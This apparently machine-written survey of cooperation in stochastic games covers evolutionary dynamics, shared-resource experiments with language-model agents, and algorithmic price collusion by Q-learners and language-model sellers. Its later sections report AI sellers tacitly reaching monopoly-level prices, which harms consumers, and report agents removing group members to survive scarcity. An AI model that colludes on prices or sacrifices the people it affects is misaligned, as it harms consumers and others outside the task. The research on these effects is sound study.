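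Players cooperated more when defection damaged the shared resource faster. In a game with four players and five states, each cooperator contributed to a common fund, which grew by a factor that depended on the state and was then split equally. The cooperation rate was 90% when a single defection immediately removed the whole benefit of cooperating, and 77% and 68% with two slower forms of damage. When the benefit stayed high in every state, the rate was 15%, because defectors had less to lose.

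*Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* models players who interact only with their neighbours. If each player has k neighbours and the game never changes, cooperation succeeds when b/c is above k. When players' actions can change the game, the threshold becomes k − k′, where k′ measures the effect of those changes.

#### Players who cannot see the state

The players in these simulations always knew which state they were in. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compared them with players who remember the last round but cannot see the state. The benefits were 1.8 and 1.3, and the cost was 1.

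In one game, any defection in the rich state sends the players to the poor state for one round, after which they return whatever they do. Players who could see the state learned to cooperate, while those who couldn't see it mostly defected. Under win-stay lose-shift, the return to the rich state comes too soon to deter defection, since a defector gains 1 and loses only 0.8. Players who can see the state can punish for longer. After a defection, they both defect once in the poor state and once more in the rich state, which sends them back to the poor state, where they resume cooperating.

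In another game, the players leave the poor state only if at least one of them cooperates there. Ordinary win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium in this game, and players cooperated slightly more when they could not see the state. When they could see it, many strategies did almost as well as win-stay lose-shift. The population drifted among these strategies, some of which defectors could invade. Information about the resource therefore helps cooperation when players need it to punish effectively, but it can slightly reduce cooperation when they don't.

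### Gathering apples and emptying orchards

In all these games, cooperation is a single move, but a fisher conserves a lake through many decisions over time, none of which is cooperative on its own. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues named such situations sequential social dilemmas and studied them with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of action values.

In Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two independent learners move about a grid and collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Firing earns no reward, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. The researchers measured aggression by how often an agent fired. They also sorted the trained agents into more and less aggressive groups and had them play each other, which produced a two-by-two payoff table for entire policies.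 They could then check whether the table had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. A higher γ also made them more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Patience here mainly increased the value of having the apples to oneself, whereas in the folk theorem it helps cooperation because others retaliate.

Julien Pérolat and colleagues, also in 2017, put twelve learning agents in an orchard where apples regrow faster near other apples and never regrow in a patch that agents have stripped bare. As the agents got better at collecting apples, they emptied the orchard and their total reward fell. Later they learned to drive one another away with the beam, which left fewer agents harvesting at any time and allowed the apples to recover.

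No single measure of cooperation describes that outcome well, so Pérolat and colleagues reported four: the total reward, how equally the agents shared it, how late in the episode they were still collecting, and how much of the time agents were in play rather than temporarily removed. In the later phase, the orchard lasted longer, but agents spent more time removed from play. Researchers studying language models in similar games have since used several measures for the same reason.

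### How exploration can help

The coin-tossing learners in the first example end up defecting because of where they start. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a moderate amount of random behaviour can remove this dependence.

Their learners use an actor–critic method. A "critic" estimates the value of each action in each state, and an "actor" gradually raises the probability of actions with higher values. The learner also receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a strength of η. If z is the log-odds of cooperating in some state and D is the amount by which the value of cooperating exceeds that of defecting, the actor follows

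dz/dt = D − ηz.

Without the bonus, an advantage that an action had long ago still influences the learner. The bonus makes every preference fade unless a current advantage sustains it, so the influence of an old advantage lasts for a time of about 1/η. Geng and colleagues derive this equation by assuming that the critic learns much faster than the actor, so its estimates are accurate for the current strategies.

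They applied it to a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 5. Any defection moves both players to a degraded state that pays 0, from which they return with probability 0.05 in each round. The discount factor is 0.9. If the other player cooperates with probability x in the good state, then

D = −1 + 0.9x · (value of the good state − value of the degraded state).

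The factor x appears because one player's cooperation preserves the good state only if the other cooperates too. When both learners behave identically, the stable outcomes have the following cooperation rates in the good state.

| Exploration strength η | Stable cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% and nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52% and nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

When there are two stable rates, the starting point determines which one the learners reach. Geng and colleagues found that about half of all starting points led to cooperation at η = 0.5, and all of them did at η = 1.5. With stronger exploration, some or all learners end up choosing almost at random.

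The middle value of exploration works because it is enough to undo the preference for defection but not the much stronger preference for cooperation. Defecting is better than cooperating by at most 1 point. But when both players nearly always cooperate, cooperating is better by about 24 points, since a defection would take them out of the good state for twenty rounds on average.

Exploration also stabilised learning in a game of matching pennies with two states. In the first state, one player wins if the coins match, and in the second, the same player wins if they differ. The state changes whenever that player chooses heads. At γ = 0.95 without exploration, learning was chaotic, and tiny differences in the starting strategies led to very different paths. With η = 0.1, learners from ten starting points all settled on choosing heads half the time, which is the equilibrium.

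These results do not automatically carry over to games such as Gathering. Geng and colleagues point out that cooperation there requires a coordinated series of actions. Random individual steps may not produce such a series and may interrupt one already under way. Exploration also does not create a reason to cooperate; in their example, the environment already provided one.

### When the state does not record past help

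A state can replace memory only if it depends on the behaviour that players want to reward or punish. In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) construct a two-round game in which the state does not depend on that behaviour. In the first round, player A can give up 0.1 to give player B 1. A random draw then selects one of two states, regardless of what A did. In the second round, B can give A 9 without losing anything. B also gets 10 if the second state was drawn.

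If B can remember the first round, B can adopt the strategy of helping A only if A helped first. A then gives up 0.1 to help and ends with 8.9 on average, while B gets 6. If B's strategy can depend only on the state, A's decision has no effect on what B does later, so A never helps and B gets 5 in every equilibrium. A may still get 9 if B chooses to help anyway.

B's promise is credible because B loses nothing by keeping it. If helping reduced B's payoff by even 0.01, B would refuse in the last round, and memory would no longer help.

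Lu and colleagues suggest adding a money balance to the state as a compact record of past help. They tested this on two independent Q-learners who took turns for 20 rounds. On its turn, an agent could help by giving up 1 point of reward to give the other 100. Without money, both learned never to help and earned 0. With money, each agent started with one unit of it, which it could pay the other for help. An agent that was paid had to help. Each agent helped on all ten of its turns and earned 10 × 100 − 10 × 1 = 990 points.

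The binding contract and the balance contributed to this increase along with the record. The agents knew which round was the last, so by backward induction they would have had no reason to help, even if they remembered everything. The contract solved that problem, and the balance limited how much help an agent could buy before it had to provide some.

### Language models with a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of language models with a renewable resource. In one of its three scenarios, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, fishing ends for good. The agents can therefore catch 10 tonnes each, or 50 in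 total, every month indefinitely.

If four agents always take 10 tonnes a month, the fifth can take the other 60 at once and end the game. Doing so is worth more than taking 10 a month forever only if γ is below 5/6. An agent that takes 10 tonnes in each of a simulation's twelve months gets 120, so even a selfish agent should wait until close to the end before emptying the lake.

Most models of the time did not wait, and several emptied the resource in the first month of every run, ending with 20 units each. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. Smaller models rarely or never succeeded. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents and told it to care only about its own profit, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell to 33.3%. Letting agents talk reduced overuse, and so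 did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of a large catch, which is different from impatience.

Newer models do better. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight of them on a version of the lake in which each agent needs 7 tonnes a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. In half of the simulations, agents could also write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if the majority voted for them. In the first three columns of figures, the lake can feed everyone. In the last column, it shrinks until it yields only 28 tonnes a month, enough for four agents. Each figure is based on five runs.

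| Model | Lake lasted 12 months, no laws | And nobody starved | Nobody starved, with laws | Shrinking lake lasted 12 months, no laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
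| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

A run counts as lasting only if at least one agent is still active at the end. The survival of the resource is not a sufficient measure. With Mistral Large 3, the agents never took more than the lake could replace, yet on average only 1.6 of the five were left after twelve months. Each figure is based on five runs, so differences between individual models may be due to chance. With laws, the pooled share of runs without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%, but this improvement is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

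When the lake could not feed everyone, laws hardly helped, and only one run in 40 ended without starvation. Agents often proposed removing members so the rest could live on what remained, but they almost always voted such laws down. Across all three versions of the lake, they passed only 1.6% of removal laws when the ballot named the members to be removed. Starting the group with 100 units of savings raised the share of runs without starvation to 27.5%, mostly because agents voted to share the savings. Letting the models reason at length had an equally large effect, but in those runs the groups survived by removing members.

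Both experiments allowed agents to talk. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without communication and compared two ways of prompting the models. The total catch was 207 when each agent had to predict what the others would do and respond to that, and 400 when each used its own role and the shared situation to work out how the group should divide the resource. Identical agents tend to make the same prediction and respond to it in the same way, so predicting one another does little to coordinate them.

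Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, removed the record of past behaviour as well. Four copies of a model drew electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds, without knowing how long the game would last. They saw the current level of the reserve but not what the others had taken or contributed, so the state was their only information about the past. The researchers prompted each agent to maintain its own supply throughout the run, and warned it that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

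GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve almost perfectly when it could renew itself fast enough to meet demand. When demand was 10% or 20% higher than the reserve's fastest possible rate of renewal, all three depleted it, though the agents could have avoided this by using less electricity or contributing more of their own. With demand 20% higher, the reserve was on average 39% to 58% below the level at which it renews fastest.

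Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated how selfish players would behave if each used a fixed rule for drawing, saving and contributing. At γ = 0.95, these players preserve the reserve in every condition, without communicating or remembering one another's actions. At γ = 0.90, they deplete it under scarcity, and at the higher level of demand they leave it 58% below that level on average. The models therefore behaved like players with an effective horizon of about ten rounds rather than twenty.

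This comparison describes the results of the models' choices, not how they made them. An agent that values the future but misjudges how quickly the reserve recovers could deplete it just as an impatient agent would. Telling the agents exactly how each withdrawal would affect later supply would help separate the two explanations, since it should change the behaviour of an agent that had miscalculated but not of an impatient one.

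## Pricing algorithms in repeated competition

Sellers who repeatedly set prices against the same rivals face a repeated game much like the prisoner's dilemma. All of them earn more when prices are high, but each can win customers by undercutting the others. By the folk theorem, patient sellers can sustain high prices in equilibrium, but low prices are also an equilibrium. Many firms now leave pricing to software, and economists want to know which prices learning programs reach when nobody programs them to cooperate. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover programs that arrive at high prices independently.

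### The pricing game

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, firm i sells

qᵢ = e^(4(2−pᵢ)) / (e^(4(2−p₁)) + e^(4(2−p₂)) + 1)

and earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The factor 4 determines how readily customers switch to a cheaper product.

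| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473, the one-shot equilibrium | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925, the highest joint profit | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.662, firm 2 stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

The competitive price is 1.473, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, is 1.925. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price gains 0.074 once. If both firms then charge the competitive price forever, it earns 0.114 less in every later round than it would have at the monopoly price, so grim trigger sustains the monopoly price when γ is at least about 0.39.

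Calvano and colleagues let each program see only the two prices from the previous round. They allowed 15 prices, evenly spaced from 1.43 to 1.97, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states. This makes the game a stochastic game in which the next state is the pair of prices the firms just charged. A stationary strategy can punish a price cut because the state shows that a cut occurred and, unlike the fish stock in the previous section, which firm made it.

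### Two Q-learners in a market

Each firm used an independent Q-learner with one estimate for each of the 15 prices in each of the 225 states, or 3,375 in all. The state included the rival's last price, but the program had no model of how the rival learned, so, as is usual with independent learners, its best response could change as the rival's behavior changed. The discount factor γ was 0.95, and in the main experiment the learning rate α was 0.15. In round t, a program chose a random price with probability e^(−βt), where β was 0.000004. This probability fell to 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

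Training ended when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. This took from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on how quickly exploration faded. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

The profit gain is 0% when the firms earn the competitive profit and 100% when they earn the monopoly profit. The average gain was 85%, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per firm per round. This average stayed between 70% and 90% for all 10,000 combinations of α and β tested. In 64% of sessions, prices settled at constant levels, though the two firms often charged different prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually every two rounds.

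High prices alone do not show that the programs had learned to deter undercutting, because the programs might have failed to discover that undercutting was profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues took trained pairs and forced one program to cut its price for a single round, to the level that maximised its immediate profit. Both programs then followed their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in the next round, and in most cases both had returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. From a price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

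After a small forced price cut, both programs then charged less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues regard this as a sign of punishment, because they would not expect prices to overshoot if the system were only returning to its resting point.

They also varied the market:

| Version | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms, γ = 0.95, memory of one round | 85% |
| γ = 0.35 | 16% |
| Three firms | 64% |
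| Four firms | 56% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

The figure for γ = 0.35 is close to competitive pricing, since rounding the competitive price up to the next of the 15 allowed prices already produces a gain of about 12%. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish a rival, gained only slightly more than this. These two results are the best evidence that the high prices depend on expected future play.

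The results match the theory only roughly. The profit gain starts to fall well before γ drops to the level at which theory rules out the monopoly price. As γ falls below 0.35, the profit gain rises slightly again, perhaps because a lower γ also makes the programs give more weight to recent results.

### Learned threats or incomplete learning

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) uses the distinction between genuine and spurious collusion that Calvano and colleagues introduced in later work. Collusion is genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if prices are high only because the programs have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

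John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that the updating rule can greatly affect prices. A standard Q-learner updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged. When short-sighted programs also updated the estimates for every other price they could have charged, prices fell to the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the standard learners in that study charged high prices because they explored mechanically rather than at random. They maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

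Chica and colleagues prove that spurious collusion is possible even with random exploration. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and both firms happen to charge the same high price in every round of the exploration phase. The estimate for that price becomes positive, while the others stay at 0. When exploration ends, both firms charge the high price forever, because neither has learned what undercutting would earn. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance determines which price the firms end up charging.

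Their proof shows that this outcome has a positive probability but does not show that it is common. If all 15 prices are equally likely, the chance that both firms pick a particular one in the first round alone is 1 in 225. Calvano and colleagues' programs also explored far more, trying every price in every state about 20 times on average. In most of those trials, however, the rival was also choosing at random, so the programs' estimates reflect random play that has stopped by the end of training.

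#### An audit of trained programs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs in the same market. Their prices averaged about 1.775, or 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Because profits change little near the monopoly price, two firms that both charge 1.775 get about 86% of the possible profit gain, close to the original 85%. The new pairs also reacted to a forced price cut as the original pairs had. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then switched learning off and tested the strategies in other ways.

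- They forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, and the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found that price wars follow increases as well as cuts. A trigger strategy may punish any departure from the agreed prices, so this does not rule out punishment, but the reaction is clearly not specific to undercutting.
- In 914 pairs, play ended at the same prices or in the same cycle from every one of the 225 states. Pairs with random tables also returned to their earlier prices after a forced change 70% of the time, though they took 14 rounds on average instead of five. A return to the old prices is therefore weak evidence of a learned strategy.
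- They matched programs from different pairs, and the price index fell from 67% to 13%. When the programs faced a grim-trigger player that started by cooperating, 77% undercut it within four rounds and so lost its cooperation for good.

The programs' failure with new partners shows that they had not learned a general method of cooperating. The original pairs may still have had effective threats, since a threat may work only between two players who have adapted to each other.

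The best-reply test is more relevant to the dispute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each program's exact best reply to its partner's fixed strategy, as in the earlier example with tit-for-tat. A single forced price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But playing the best reply would have raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both programs were already playing best replies in only one pair. The learned reactions therefore deter a firm from cutting its price once and then returning to its old strategy, but not from better-planned deviations.

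This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and that programs lost only 0.2% on average by not playing a best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the 0.2% as the gain from changing one price and then returning to the learned strategy. If so, both results can be right, because a deviation takes play into unfamiliar states where further improvements may be available. At γ = 0.95, improvements in every round can add up to 20 times the value of a single one.

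The 17.5% gain may also partly reflect shorter training. Most of these programs trained for a fixed two million rounds, with a restart every 10,000. For five pairs that trained until they met the original stopping rule, the average gain from a best reply was 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to tell whether longer training would eliminate the gain. On present evidence, the programs react in ways that make simple undercutting unprofitable, but many of the high prices persist because neither program has found a better reply.

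#### Slow learning and similar programs

The 850,000 rounds of training would also take implausibly long in a real market, about eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues respond that profits start to rise long before training ends and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. However, their rematching experiment shows the limits of such training. When they paired trained programs with new partners and left learning on, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

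*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It also reports that Q-learners show no collusion if they explore enough. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that coordination may be easier when both firms use the same kind of program.

High prices harm consumers equally whether or not threats support them, but the distinction matters for the remedy. If a threat sustains the prices, regulators could test the program for it, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. If the prices depend on two programs having adapted to each other, a new competitor or retraining could disrupt them, at least until the programs adapt again.

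### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because firms seldom disclose how their software works. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred this from abrupt changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices and how quickly it responded to rivals.

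*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. If the software merely helped stations predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should have benefited too. The result therefore suggests that the software changed how the stations competed.

The data do not show whether the programs learned by trial and error or followed fixed rules, whether rivals used the same supplier, or what would have happened if a station had undercut its rivals. Some of the abrupt changes may also have had other causes. Stations that adopt the programs may differ from those that don't, so Assad and colleagues used adoption across a station's brand to correct for this. The correction works only if adoption elsewhere in the brand affects a station's margins solely through that station's own adoption.

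Prices can also rise without two learning programs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay's finding that all sellers' prices go up when only some adopt faster pricing technology.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without first being trained in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed pairs of models in a market like Calvano and colleagues' for 300 rounds. After each round, each model received both models' prices and its own sales and profit, but not the demand formula. The prompt gave long-term profit as the goal and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the rival was a program.

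Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed by only a few lines. One repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but profits were close to the monopoly level with the first prompt. The main results also held in a later test with GPT-5.2.

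The models tended to answer a rival's low price with several rounds of low prices, and this response faded over time. With the prompt that produced higher prices, the response was stronger and the models wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a session and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices.

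This is better evidence than a correlation between what models write and what they do, because the researchers changed the text themselves. It shows that concern about price wars helps keep prices high. Determining whether that concern is justified would require calculating the best reply to the rival, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for Q-learners.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether high prices survive when sellers differ. They used models based on DeepSeek-R1 as sellers and set each seller's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

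| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| One with more and one with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
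| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences between sellers usually weaken collusion, which supports the criticism that experiments with identical programs exaggerate it. Differences in model size are an exception. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle than two models of the same size.

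The figure for three sellers is surprising, because collusion is normally harder with more firms. Part of the explanation may be that prices have more room to rise. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two firms and 46% above it with three. The three models also took longer to coordinate than two did.

Sellers can also cooperate by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language models chose quantities of several goods over repeated rounds. Models that kept a memory of earlier rounds came to specialise in different goods without communicating directly.

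### How a learning rule can select an equilibrium

In Chica and colleagues' model, exploration stops, and chance determines which price the firms end up charging. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study learners that never stop exploring but explore less when they are doing well, and show that this behavior can determine which equilibrium the players reach.

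All players see the same public signals, which may be noisy, and remember the last L of them. These L signals are the state. Learning takes place in long blocks of rounds called epochs:

1. Each player has a belief about the others' strategies and plays an approximate best reply to it throughout the epoch.
2. At the end of the epoch, each player may test this belief against what they observed. A player who rejects the belief draws a new one at random.
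3. A player whose belief passes the test may still draw a new one, with probability ξ^f(V). Here ξ is a small positive number, V is the discounted payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the third step, with ξ = 0.01 and f chosen so that the exponent is the normalised payoff. If both players cooperate, each expects 3, so a player whose belief passes a test still replaces it with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If both defect, each expects 1, and the probability is one in a hundred. In an equilibrium that gives one player 4 and the other 1.2, the player who gets 1.2 replaces a belief that has passed about once in 250 tests. The worst-off player is the most likely to disrupt any equilibrium, so the equilibria that last longest are those in which the worst-off player does best.

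Wang and Wu prove in general that, as ξ approaches 0, the players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest f(V) across players. If all players use the same f, these are the equilibria with the highest minimum payoff. A player whose f assigns lower values to the same payoffs explores more readily, which can shift the outcome in that player's favour.

A longer memory cannot lower this minimum, because players who remember L + 1 signals can ignore the oldest one and play as before. It may raise the minimum by making new punishments possible.

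Wang and Wu then apply the result to firms that choose quantities instead of prices. They assume that some combination of quantities gives every firm more profit than the one-shot equilibrium does. The firms can sustain that combination with punishments like those in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, returning to the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds whenever a signal indicates a deviation.

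This requires the firms to remember enough signals, be patient enough and see one another's quantities accurately enough. An equilibrium then exists in which every firm earns more than in the one-shot equilibrium, and the learning rule selects one whose minimum profit is at least about as high. Repeating the one-shot equilibrium forever is still an equilibrium, but the firms do not stay there in the long run. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

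The conditions under which Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" are demanding. The players must know the payoffs and how signals depend on actions, begin and end their epochs together, and restart the game repeatedly to test beliefs about its opening rounds. The number of states also grows exponentially with L. The theorem establishes where the players spend their time in the long run, but not how long they take to get there.

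It also does not explain the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Their Q-learners explored on a fixed schedule, regardless of their profits, and had almost stopped exploring by the end of training. A pair that had settled on low prices by then had no further chance to leave them.
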